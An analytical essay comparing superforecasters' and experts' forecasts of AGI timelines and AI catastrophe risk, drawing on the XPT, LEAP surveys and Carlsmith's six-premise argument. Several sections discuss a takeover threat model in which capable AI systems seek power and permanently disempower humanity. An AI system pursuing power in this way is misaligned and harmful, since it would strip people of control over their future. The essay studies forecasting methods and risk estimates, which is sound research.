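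With the superforecasters' inputs, the model's median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090. The most optimistic values in their 90% ranges gave about 2065, and the most pessimistic gave a date after 2100. The spending inputs made the largest difference. Cotra started from what companies would be willing to pay if they thought they could build a transformative system, up to a ceiling of 1% of GDP. Many XPT participants multiplied current costs by a modest factor. These different ways of reasoning about spending therefore moved the dates apart, separately from any views about what the computing power would achieve.

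Even with these cautious inputs, the model gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters themselves gave 3.75%. If both figures describe the same event, the superforecasters accepted a set of trends but gave the event only about a tenth of the probability those trends seemed to imply. A general distrust of long arguments would explain this gap.

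A belief about AI itself would also explain this. Several XPT teams argued that more computing power would not be enough for human-level AI without fundamental breakthroughs. Hadshar doubts that participants would accept the model's assumptions. Someone can trust multi-step arguments in general and still ignore the model's output because they don't believe that brain-sized amounts of computation produce brain-like abilities.

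*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* repeated the exercise with a model from the research group Epoch AI, which estimates the required computation from scaling laws. It also covers the experts:

| | Model's output for 2070, using the group's inputs | Group's own estimate for 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 53% | 3.75% |
| Experts on all risks | 65% | 16% |

The experts put the probability of transformative AI at 16%, about a quarter of the model's output for their group, and the superforecasters put it at 3.75%, about a fourteenth of the output for theirs. Since the two outputs are fairly close, the groups' beliefs about computing trends explain only a little of the difference between their estimates. Most of it comes from how far each group departed from the model. The common-cause explanation would predict this, but a stronger belief among superforecasters that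 AI needs new breakthroughs would have the same effect.

### What the superforecasters were asked

The 35% and the 3.75% may not describe the same event. Cotra's model estimates when the computing power for transformative AI becomes affordable. The survey defined the arrival of transformative AI as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. A machine could be capable of most mental work without causing such growth, if businesses adopted it slowly or governments restricted it.

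The superforecasters' answers varied greatly depending on the event they were asked to forecast. One tournament question asked whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written extensively about advanced AI, would say that AGI exists.

| Event | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|
| "Advanced AI", as the XPT defined it | 50% by 2060 |
| Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100 |
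| Cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or changes the world as deeply | 13% by 2070 |
| World economy grows by more than 15% in a year | 3.75% by 2070 |

With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives 20% by 2050 and 60% by 2100. On the Bostrom question, the superforecasters gave almost the same probability of AGI by 2050 as the model did, and a higher one by 2100. These answers would be surprising if distrust of long arguments had made them reject the model's conclusion.

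The forecasters discussed the Bostrom question in teams and could win rewards for accuracy, while the later survey had neither feature. But this doesn't explain their low estimate for explosive economic growth, because the tournament had also asked about it and the median probability was only 2.75% by 2100. They seem to have found explosive growth much less plausible than AGI. That belief probably explains most of the gap between 35% and 3.75%, so the gap is weak evidence about reasoning style.

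Superforecasters gave different answers even to questions about nearly the same event. About 26% thought AGI was at least 50% likely by 2070, but 38% agreed that it would arise by the end of 2072. Someone looking for a mismatch between people's arguments and their dates can therefore find one by choosing which questions to compare.

The difference between superforecasters and experts is harder to attribute to wording, since both groups answered the same questions. The median expert gave a 45.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050, more than twice the superforecasters' figure. Reasoning style is one possible explanation for this 2022 gap.

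### Superforecasters overtake the experts

In 2026, superforecasters were no longer giving later dates than experts. They should have been if reference-class reasoning makes people's dates late and superforecasters are its best-known practitioners. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them about AGI, the length of software tasks that AI could complete, and AI's effect on society.

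| Median forecast | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, assuming it comes before 2100 | 2047 | 2050 |
| AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2028 | 2030 |
| Longest software task completed with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.5 hours | 3.4 hours |

Task length here is the time a human expert would need. To count as AGI, a system must outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation and be on sale at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The question was when most LEAP panellists would agree that such a system existed.

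Both groups put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%. If the other 20% is included, the experts' median would be in the late 2050s, judging from their answers for other probabilities. The superforecasters' median would also be later, so the correction doesn't restore the two groups' 2022 order.

LEAP's version of AGI is much harder to achieve than the XPT's "advanced AI", so it would be wrong to subtract these dates from the XPT's 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for AI experts. The superforecasters' change is more striking given this difference, because in 2026 they gave an earlier date for the harder milestone than they had given for the easier one in 2022.

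LEAP also measured changes in the same people's opinions. In summer 2025 and spring 2026, it asked how important AI would be by 2040 on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. The scale puts credit cards at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity at level 8 (a technology of the century), and agriculture at level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 to 7.89, and the experts' rose by 0.20 to 8.06. The public's average rose by only 0.07.

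The superforecasters changed their forecasts about twice as much as the experts, but they still expected AI to have slightly less impact than the experts did. The gap between the two groups shrank from 0.36 to 0.17. Most participants (74%) stayed within one point of their earlier forecast.

One interpretation is that reasoning style never determined the date. Settled habits of reasoning are unlikely to disappear in four years. If superforecasters still reason as they did before but now give earlier dates than experts, their reasoning style can't be why their previous dates were late.

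That goes too far, because the premise is about people with the same knowledge, and everyone knew much more about AI in 2026. A difference in style can lose its effect as evidence accumulates. Under Davidson's formula, two people who start with first-year chances of 1/2 and 1/100 differ by a factor of 50. After 70 failures, they put the chance of success in the next year at 1/72 and 1/170, a little more than a twofold difference, and after 1,000 failures they almost agree. Perhaps style had a large effect on dates in 2022, when forecasters had little evidence, and a small one by 2026.

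Alternatively, superforecasters may now extrapolate trends. The question about software tasks suits this approach because METR has measured growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The superforecasters' forecast of 3.5 hours for the end of 2026 implies that the length doubles about every seven months, which would bring it to eight hours before the end of 2027. However, they forecast that it would reach eight hours in 2028, and the experts forecast 2030. Both groups therefore expected growth to slow, but the superforecasters stayed closer to the trend.

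This fits the idea that superforecasters had started to rely on measured trends, though dates alone can't show how people arrived at them. Superforecasters who relied on trends could still have been reasoning from the record, which by 2026 contained several years of rapid growth as well as decades of disappointment. Someone who consistently trusts past data could have given a late date in 2022 and an early one in 2026.

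LEAP's experts may also differ in background from the XPT's. Only nine AI experts gave a date in the XPT, and many of its experts had links to effective altruism. When LEAP began, its experts included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy. In LEAP's first three surveys, in 2025, these experts already agreed with superforecasters on most questions, and where the groups differed, the experts tended to expect slightly more progress. Much of the gap in the XPT may have come from whom the organisers recruited.

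Recruitment is the most convincing explanation of why superforecasters' and experts' dates were so close to begin with. It can't explain why superforecasters raised their impact ratings more than experts did, since those figures follow the same people. But it does make the XPT's fourteen-year gap poor evidence for an effect of reasoning style, because the gap seems to depend on which experts take part and what everyone knows at the time.

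### Models fitted to trends

The AI Futures Project makes forecasts by combining a model of AI research with measured trends. Two of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026, though their style of reasoning presumably stayed much the same.

Their model predicts the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. All their dates assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, without governments slowing it down. The model originally relied on METR's measurements of task length. The forecasters grew dissatisfied with these because nobody knew what task length would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether task length would start growing faster along the way.

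In 2026 they added two other measures, the revenue of the leading AI company and how much AI speeds up programmers' work. Their simplest calculation uses the speed-up. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the improvement over working without AI (the speed-up minus one) was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The improvement therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

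Kokotajlo's inputs came from several kinds of reasoning. For the growth rate, he drew on surveys in which Anthropic's employees reported that their speed-up had risen from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. He thought they probably exaggerated, and chose a slower rate partly out of deference to two other researchers. The twentyfold threshold is a judgement about how AI and human programmers would work together, because nobody has yet observed an Automated Coder. He also treated 1.04 times as a lower limit on the current speed-up, based on a METR study. Starting from that figure, the same calculation gives nearly four years to reach the threshold.

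Kokotajlo found it reassuring that task length, programming speed and revenue all led to about the same date. He also compared events with *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario the group had published in 2025. He judged that progress was about 75% as fast as in the scenario, which would mean an Automated Coder arrives in mid-2027. These checks are not fully independent, since the forecasters chose many of the inputs themselves and acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured numbers that supported their existing views.

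It is hard to say whether these forecasts come from first principles or from the historical record. The forecasters also adjusted for the chance that their model was wrong. Lifland moved his date later to allow for unknown mistakes. He had done the same with an earlier model and was glad he did. Another member of the group lowered the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

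## Does reasoning style move the estimate of catastrophe?

The third premise of the common-cause explanation is that reasoning style changes people's risk estimates, even among people who know the same things about AI. The closest thing to a direct test is the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment in which members of the public gave far lower probabilities of extinction from AI after seeing the odds of some rare events. They had learned nothing new about AI, but some of them simply picked the lowest number offered, so the drop may have had little to do with how they reasoned.

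The rest of the evidence is indirect. It comes from working out what various reference classes imply, and from an exercise in which superforecasters assigned their own probabilities to a long argument for AI catastrophe.

### Reference classes for extinction

*Homo sapiens* has survived for about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries, so Laplace's rule puts the chance of extinction in the next century at 1 in 3,002, or about 0.03%. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, cite an estimate based on the survival record of the much older genus *Homo*. It puts the chance of extinction from natural causes below 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01% per century. XPT participants put the chance of natural extinction by 2100 at 0.004%, well below that limit.

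These records are informative about asteroids and volcanoes, which have threatened people all along, but none of the 3,000 centuries contained advanced AI. A forecaster could instead count only the years since 1945, when people first had weapons that might destroy civilisation, but that record is too short to correct the 50% chance of extinction that Laplace's rule assumes for the first year. After 80 years of survival, the rule still gives a 48% chance of extinction by 2100, which nobody should believe. If the forecaster started with a first-year chance of one in 10,000, she would get 0.7% by 2100, and the 80 years of survival would hardly have affected her answer.

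Another option is to count feared dangers that never arrived. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins mention the fear, now half a century old, that population growth would make civilisation collapse, although researchers increasingly expect the population to peak and start falling within this century. They also mention the worry that particle colliders might create a black hole. Estimates of the chance of catastrophe at one American collider ranged from one in 100,000 to one in 50 million.

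If there have been 20 such false alarms and no true ones, Laplace's rule gives the next one a chance of 1 in 22, or 4.5%. It would take about 260 false alarms to lower that to the XPT superforecasters' 0.38%. Simply counting false alarms gives a higher risk than the sceptics do, so they must have started from a lower estimate or relied on something else. The record is also biased, because nobody would have survived to record a correct alarm about extinction.

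The concerned participants in the institute's 2023 project preferred the reference class of species that had met a more intelligent one. In *Assessing the Causes of Late Pleistocene Extinctions on the Continents*, Barnosky and colleagues (2004) counted more than 150 genera of large animals alive 50,000 years ago, of which at least 97, or about 65%, were extinct by 10,000 years ago. Humans and a changing climate both contributed, and Africa, where large animals had evolved alongside humans, lost far fewer genera. The losses also took up to 40,000 years, so they are weak evidence about what could happen by 2100.

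A broader reference class, mammal species that have shared the planet with humans, gives a much lower figure. Fewer than 2% have died out since 1500, according to the International Union for Conservation of Nature. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. He thinks a more important difference is that people can control much of the process that produces AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution.

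Contact between human societies is another possible reference class. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate that epidemics killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas after Europeans arrived. Someone reasoning from this case would assign a high probability to catastrophe and a low one to extinction, though disease was the main cause of death, not superior intelligence.

| Reference class | Record | Implied risk |
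|---|---|---|
| Centuries of human existence | No extinction in about 3,000 | 0.03% per century |
| Years since 1945 | No extinction in 80 | 48% by 2100 |
| Feared dangers, if there have been 20 | No extinction from any of them | 4.5% for the next one |
| Mammal species since 1500 | Fewer than 2% lost | Under 2% |
| Genera of large animals, 50,000 to 10,000 years ago | At least 97 of about 150 lost | About 65% |

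Trusting base rates does not by itself lead to a low risk estimate, because someone who trusts them could defend any of these figures. Her estimate depends mostly on whether she thinks AI resembles a particle collider or a new species, which is a belief about AI rather than about how to reason.

### Carlsmith's argument

Joseph Carlsmith's report, written while he was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, is the best-known attempt to estimate the probability of each step towards an AI catastrophe. It concerns systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They understand the world well enough to see what gaining power over people would achieve. Carlsmith worries that power would be useful to such a system for almost any objective, so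 a system with faulty objectives might try to take power from humans and stop them from taking it back.

He divided the argument into six premises about what happens by 2070. Each probability assumes that all the previous premises are true.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%). The main doubt is that collections of narrow, specialised programs might do the same work.
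3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%). Carlsmith expected smaller accidents to come first, and thought people might learn enough from them to prevent this.
5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
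6. This loss of power is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the future open to humanity (95%).

The probability that all six are true is the product:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.05

Carlsmith put little weight on the exact figure of 5%. When he used the lowest and highest values he found reasonable for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

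The argument has the form that sceptics are supposed to distrust, yet its first estimate was only 5%, close to the 3% that the XPT's AI experts gave for extinction by 2100. A conclusion that depends on six steps can easily be unlikely even if each step is fairly likely.

### Superforecasters on the same premises

Open Philanthropy funded a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a company that runs a panel of superforecasters, for the panel to review the report and estimate the same six probabilities. The two sides can therefore be compared with the form of the argument held fixed. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Twenty-one superforecasters, ten of them classed as AI experts, first answered alone in September 2022. They later discussed their answers on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them,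 and the group made its final forecasts in May 2023.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters' median, 2023 | Carlsmith's figure divided by theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Systems feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 0.8 |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 58% | 0.7 |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 2.6 |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% | 8 |
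| 6. The loss is a catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.4 |
| Product of the six | 5% | 0.2% | 25 |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% | 5 |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises a higher combined probability than Carlsmith did, 42% against his 21%. Their overall product is lower than his entirely because of the last three premises, which multiply to 0.5% for them and 25% for him. The fifth premise matters most. If the superforecasters had given it Carlsmith's 40% and kept their other answers, their overall product would have been 1.7%.

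The sixth premise is partly a question of ethics, as Carlsmith pointed out. A forecaster who thinks that a world run by AI systems might turn out well could give it a low probability regardless of how she reasons about the future. Without this premise, the products of the remaining probabilities are 5.4% and 0.5%, so a tenfold gap remains.

These answers don't fit well with a general distrust of long arguments. Someone who distrusted long arguments might doubt every step, or accept the steps and then reject the result. But 12 of the 21 forecasters who first answered alone gave an overall estimate close to the product of their own six answers. Two others gave overall estimates much higher than their answers implied. One of these had a product of 0.4% and an overall estimate of 15%, perhaps because they were thinking of routes to catastrophe outside the six premises.

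A difference in style could still have affected the probabilities given to particular premises. Disasters costing more than $1 trillion have happened. Covid-19, for example, cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate. But humanity has never lost power to anything, and the superforecasters and Carlsmith differed most on the premise that it would lose power to AI. A forecaster who relies on precedent or expects slow change would give that premise a low probability, but so would one who believes that governments would shut down AI systems after a trillion dollars of damage. The medians don't show which of these reasons the forecasters had.

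The first row of the table fits poorly with the common-cause explanation. The superforecasters thought that dangerously capable systems were more likely to be feasible by 2070 than Carlsmith did, but thought catastrophe less likely. A single difference in reasoning style that shortened timeline estimates and raised risk estimates would not produce that combination. However, the comparison is with only one person, and the same superforecasters gave just a 40% chance of AGI by 2070, so under a different definition their feasibility estimate might have been lower than Carlsmith's.

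The usual link does appear among the superforecasters. The five who gave a single overall estimate of 5% or more all put the first premise at 60% or higher. None of the seven who put the first premise at 35% or lower gave an overall estimate above 0.5%. Some of this is arithmetic, because the first premise is one of the six numbers being multiplied. But superforecasters presumably reason in fairly similar ways, so the pattern is some evidence that the link holds among people with the same reasoning style.

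The forecasters also disagreed widely with one another, which the medians don't show. Their answers to the fifth premise ran from 0% to 70%, and three of the 21 gave at least Carlsmith's 40%. Discussion didn't make the group's answers to different questions more consistent. Between the first round and the last, the fifth premise's median fell from 13.5% to 5% and the sixth premise's from 76.5% to 40%, but the median overall estimate rose from 0.3% to 1%. The later figures include extra forecasters, so it is hard to say how much anyone changed their mind.

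Carlsmith changed his estimate only a little. He was not persuaded by the reviewers' written arguments, doubted that a record on short-range questions justified deferring to them on long-range ones, and already knew that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. But he became somewhat more sceptical of his inside view, partly because investors and academic economists also seemed not to expect explosive growth from AI.

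### Steps to disaster and conditions for survival

Carlsmith's argument treats safety as the default, since a catastrophe requires six things to happen. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project disagreed about whether that is the right default, and the choice can affect the estimate more than anything else. If disaster requires five steps, each with a 50% chance given the ones before, the risk is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If survival instead requires five conditions with those same chances, the chance of survival is about 3% and the risk is about 97%.

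Both calculations multiply five numbers, and neither uses a base rate. A person who trusts multi-step arguments could accept either one, so trusting such arguments doesn't determine her risk estimate, and neither does trusting base rates.

In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the AI Futures Project forecaster Eli Lifland objected to Carlsmith's default. He thought people should ask how they might reach a state in which catastrophe was extremely unlikely, and that asking how they might avoid catastrophe instead biased Carlsmith and his readers towards low estimates. Nate Soares, who has long argued that AI is likely to destroy humanity, raised a similar objection and used fewer steps in his own estimate. He gave an 85% chance that such systems would become feasible, a 95% chance that aligning them would then be much harder, and a 95% chance that their use would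 then end in catastrophe, which multiply to about 77%.

Rewording an argument is not enough to change the default. Carlsmith rewrote his so that each of the six premises described something going right, such as "the power-seeking doesn't grow until humanity loses power", and any one of them would be enough for safety. He kept the probabilities consistent with his original ones and got the same answer, a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The estimate would change only if someone believed that safety requires several of these things to go right.

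The five-step calculation that gives 3% is right only if there is no other route to disaster, and the one that gives 97% is right only if there is no other route to survival. Engineers know from how bridges and rockets work that a well-made bridge usually stands unless several things fail together, while a new rocket explodes unless nearly everything works. Whether AI is more like the bridge or the rocket depends on how precisely its goals have to match human ones, and on whether people would get a second chance after a failure. These are questions about AI itself, although someone who generally expects the world to change slowly would probably lean towards the bridge.

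### Objections to multi-step estimates

People who divide a disaster into steps may understate the risk because they fail to imagine that the earlier steps have already happened. To estimate the probability of Carlsmith's fifth premise properly, a forecaster has to picture a world in which AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's efforts. That damage would be evidence that alignment is hard and that governments respond badly, so she should consider the next failure more likely than it looks today.

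Multiplying the chances of each step to disaster can greatly underestimate the risk if the steps all depend on the same unknown. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and disaster takes five steps. Each step has a 90% chance if alignment is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Averaged over both cases, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying the five together gives 3%. But the true risk is the average of 0.9⁵, which is 59%, and 0.1⁵, which is nearly zero. That average is about 30%, roughly ten times the first estimate.

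The same correction applies to people who list conditions for survival. If five conditions are related in this way, the chance of survival rises from 3% to about 30%, and the risk falls from 97% to about 70%. Pessimists and optimists who allowed for these connections would still disagree, but by much less.

Reluctance to give very high probabilities also lowers the result. Someone who never gives a step more than 90% can't get a total above about 53% with six steps, or about 35% with ten. People sometimes call these errors the multiple-stage fallacy. A third weakness is that the conclusion may be true even if a premise is false. For example, AI systems might seek power without the planning abilities Carlsmith described, so he treated the product of his probabilities as a lower limit and considered adding one or two percentage points.

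Carlsmith replied that using fewer steps can also mislead, because it can hide how many things have to happen. As a check, he reduced the argument to three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak test, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

People who reason from reference classes usually object that long arguments about the future have a poor record. Carlsmith shared this worry. His scenario seemed to him "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that visions of this type were generally wrong, often in ways nobody had considered. He also knew that most of his friends and colleagues worried about AI. He tried to allow for both doubts in his probabilities, though only roughly.

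To reach their estimates in this way, the sceptics would have had to distrust the concerned group's arguments almost completely. At the end of the 2023 project, Rosenberg and colleagues recorded median estimates of 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the sceptics. Suppose a sceptic agreed that the risk would be 20% if the concerned group's arguments were sound, and would otherwise have put it at zero. To arrive at 0.12%, she would have to give those arguments only a 0.6% chance of being sound. Laplace's rule would justify this only if about 165 arguments of the same kind had failed and none had succeeded. If she thought there was any risk from other causes, she would have to give the arguments an even lower chance.

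Distrust of long arguments could therefore quite easily reduce an estimate from 20% to 2%, but only extraordinary distrust would reduce it to 0.12%. The most sceptical participants probably also had specific objections, such as the difficulty of killing people in remote places.

### Whether to give a probability at all

Some critics think that neither style can support a number. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks the now popular habit of making up a probability of doom instead of thinking through many complicated considerations. A forecaster might justify a probability by counting similar cases, deducing it from a well-supported theory, or relying on her own judgement. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that human extinction by AI has no suitable reference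 class and no adequate theory, and that nobody can check a forecaster's judgement on an event this rare.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that a single probability mixes up randomness and ignorance. He imagines a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. She could give three reasonable answers to questions about rolling a star:

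- The evidence for a star covers one side in six, so her Belief is 1/6.
- Only two sides are known not to have a star, so its Plausibility is 4/6.
- One of the three sides she has seen has a star, so she might put the probability at 1/3.

Lohn proposes describing a risk with three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For the die they are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Dividing the first number by the sum of the first two gives the probability, 1/3.

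People with very different evidence can therefore report the same probability. An expert who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 25% might have a certainty of 0.25 that it will happen and 0.75 that it won't, with no ignorance. Or her certainties might be 0.001 and 0.003, with an ignorance of 0.996. In the first case she has strong evidence that catastrophe probably won't happen, and in the second she has almost no evidence either way. Lohn suggests that some of the disagreement over AI comes from this kind of imprecision. A superforecaster's 0.38% is just as ambiguous, since it could reflect firm evidence of safety or a habit of giving low numbers to anything without a precedent. Reasoning style presumably matters most when there is almost no evidence.

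The best reply is that people have to act anyway, and their actions imply some view of how large the risk is. Carlsmith gave numbers because he thought phrases such as "significant risk" were less clear and made productive disagreement harder. His table shows that he and the superforecasters differed mainly over the last three premises, which nobody could have found if they had only called the risk real or remote. Lohn's three numbers would add useful information, but a government deciding how much to spend on safety would still have to judge how much weight to give the part that represents ignorance.

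Testing the common-cause explanation requires only that more worried people give higher probabilities, even if those probabilities are inaccurate. But people differ in how they express worry as a number, which could hide an effect of reasoning style or look like one.

### Newer estimates

There seems to be no published superforecaster estimate from 2025 or 2026 that is comparable with the XPT's 0.38% for extinction or 2.13% for catastrophe. The closest source is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a LEAP survey from May and June 2026. The survey's definition of an AI catastrophe was similar to the XPT's, but the report gives medians only for experts and describes no questions about extinction.

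The experts gave separate answers for two scenarios. With slow progress, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work.

| Experts' median chance of an AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

When given no scenario, LEAP's experts put the risk at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The XPT's AI experts had put it at 12% by 2100, which is higher than LEAP's experts estimated even for rapid progress. LEAP recruited its experts more widely, so this is further evidence that the XPT's gap depended on who took part.

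Superforecasters were more worried than experts about a smaller disaster. They gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage, while experts gave 62% and the public 35%. This fits with the Good Judgment exercise, in which superforecasters accepted much of the argument that AI would be dangerous but doubted that the damage would grow until people lost control. Whatever kept their estimates of extinction low did not stop them from forecasting serious accidents.

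Forecasters with strong records don't always give low estimates of the largest risks either. In 2022, 13 members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group with an excellent tournament record, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no earlier catastrophe prevented it. The figure isn't directly comparable with the XPT's, because a takeover wouldn't necessarily kill anyone and several members had close ties to effective altruism. But these forecasters had succeeded at the same kind of questions as the XPT's superforecasters, and their estimate was closer to the concerned camp's.

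The LEAP scenarios also show how much the same forecasters' risk estimates can change with the assumed pace of progress. The experts' median for 2100 was five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. Optimists and pessimists both wrote that the risk is higher partly because faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

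## Does style explain the link better than beliefs about AI do?

Expecting AI to arrive early raises risk estimates partly by arithmetic, an effect that disappears if everyone assumes the same arrival date. When the XPT's organisers asked people to assume the same date, most of the gap in risk estimates remained. Either reasoning style or beliefs about AI could explain the remaining gap.

### Estimates that assume AGI by 2070

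The XPT's closing survey asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070, meaning that cheap AI could fully replace human labour or had changed the world as deeply. Another version of the question supposed that the world economy had grown by more than 15% in some year by then. These were the medians for 78 superforecasters and 21 to 23 AI experts:

| Chance of human extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
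|---|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| By 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, assuming AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| By 2100, assuming explosive growth by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| By 2200, assuming explosive growth by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

The top row differs from the tournament's 0.38% and 3% because it covers only people who answered the closing survey.

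Assuming AGI by 2070 raised the superforecasters' estimate from 0.225% to 1%. How far this takes them towards the experts' 3% depends on the scale:

share of the gap closed, in percentage points = (1 − 0.225) / (3 − 0.225) = 28%

share of the gap closed, on a logarithmic scale = log(1 / 0.225) / log(3 / 0.225) = 58%

The logarithmic scale measures changes as ratios. The superforecasters' estimate has to grow 13.3-fold to reach 3%, and the assumption makes it grow 4.4-fold. This scale suits the problem better because the chance of extinction by 2100 is roughly the chance that AGI arrives in time multiplied by the chance that it then kills everyone.

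But the experts' 3% is the wrong figure to compare against, because it allows for AGI arriving late or never. When the experts made the same assumption, their estimate also rose, from 2% to 6%. The ratio between the groups' estimates fell only from 8.9 to 6, which closes about 18% of the gap on a logarithmic scale. In percentage points, the gap grew from about 1.8 to 5.

Comparing the groups' dates gives a similar answer. The AI experts' 20% chance of AGI by 2070 was about 1.5 times the superforecasters' 13%, while their estimate of extinction assuming AGI was six times as high. Medians don't multiply exactly, but this comparison suggests that dates account for about a fifth of the difference in risk estimates, and expectations about what would happen once AGI existed account for the rest.

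The superforecasters expected it to happen slowly. Moving the deadline from 2100 to 2200 tripled their estimate, while the experts' rose only from 6% to 7%. This fits a general expectation that the world changes slowly, even after AGI arrives.

A serious weakness of these figures is that the survey asked for the probability of "human extinction" without naming AI as the cause. The groups' answers of 1% and 6% match the tournament's medians for extinction from any source, so some participants may have repeated their total estimate. If so, the assumption of AGI changed their estimates less than the table suggests. The AI experts' lower answer of 3% for explosive growth suggests that not everyone repeated their total.

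Good Judgment's superforecasters, who reviewed Carlsmith's argument, answered a clearer question. Assuming AGI by 2070, they gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Their estimate is twice the XPT superforecasters' 3%, but it also covers catastrophes that humanity would survive.

### The same hypothetical results

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey of eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. Respondents estimated how likely AI progress was to triple in speed, and then again assuming that AI had achieved particular results in AI research.

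The survey measured progress by effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much of it to perform equally well, effective compute has grown fourfold. Progress would count as tripling in speed if effective compute grew as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

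| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Progress triples in speed | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events in society | Over 18% | Under 0.5% |

The extreme events included world energy consumption doubling or halving in a year. The experts' probability for each event was at least 36 times the superforecasters' probability.

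The assumption about month-long projects brought the superforecasters' forecasts of the speed of progress almost level with the experts', although the experts' median hardly moved. Success on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, would have given either group little new information, because many participants already expected AI to surpass human scores on it by 2027.

Experts' and superforecasters' estimates for the extreme events did not converge when both groups assumed faster progress, even progress ten times as fast. METR reports that both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions. If assuming faster progress tripled everyone's odds of a disaster, an expert who started at 18% would go to about 40%, and a superforecaster who started at 0.5% would go to about 1.5%. The gap between them would grow from 17.5 to about 38.5 percentage points, even though they agreed about how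 much faster progress mattered.

So the groups seem to have treated the evidence in much the same way but started from very different estimates. The superforecasters accepted that AI might improve at an unprecedented rate but doubted that society would then do the same. A general distrust of claims of unprecedented change should have lowered both forecasts. Expecting society to change slowly, or holding specific beliefs about power stations and governments, would mainly lower the forecasts for extreme events.

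The participants' written reasons included beliefs of that kind. Superforecasters mentioned technical and physical barriers and thought people would intervene. They were also split on whether a tripling in speed implied AGI, while the experts generally assumed it did, so participants imagined different AI systems when they read the same scenario.

The samples were tiny, and on several questions participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude, so one more person in either group could have changed a median a lot. METR also warns that the experts, who all had some experience forecasting AI trends, don't represent AI experts in general.

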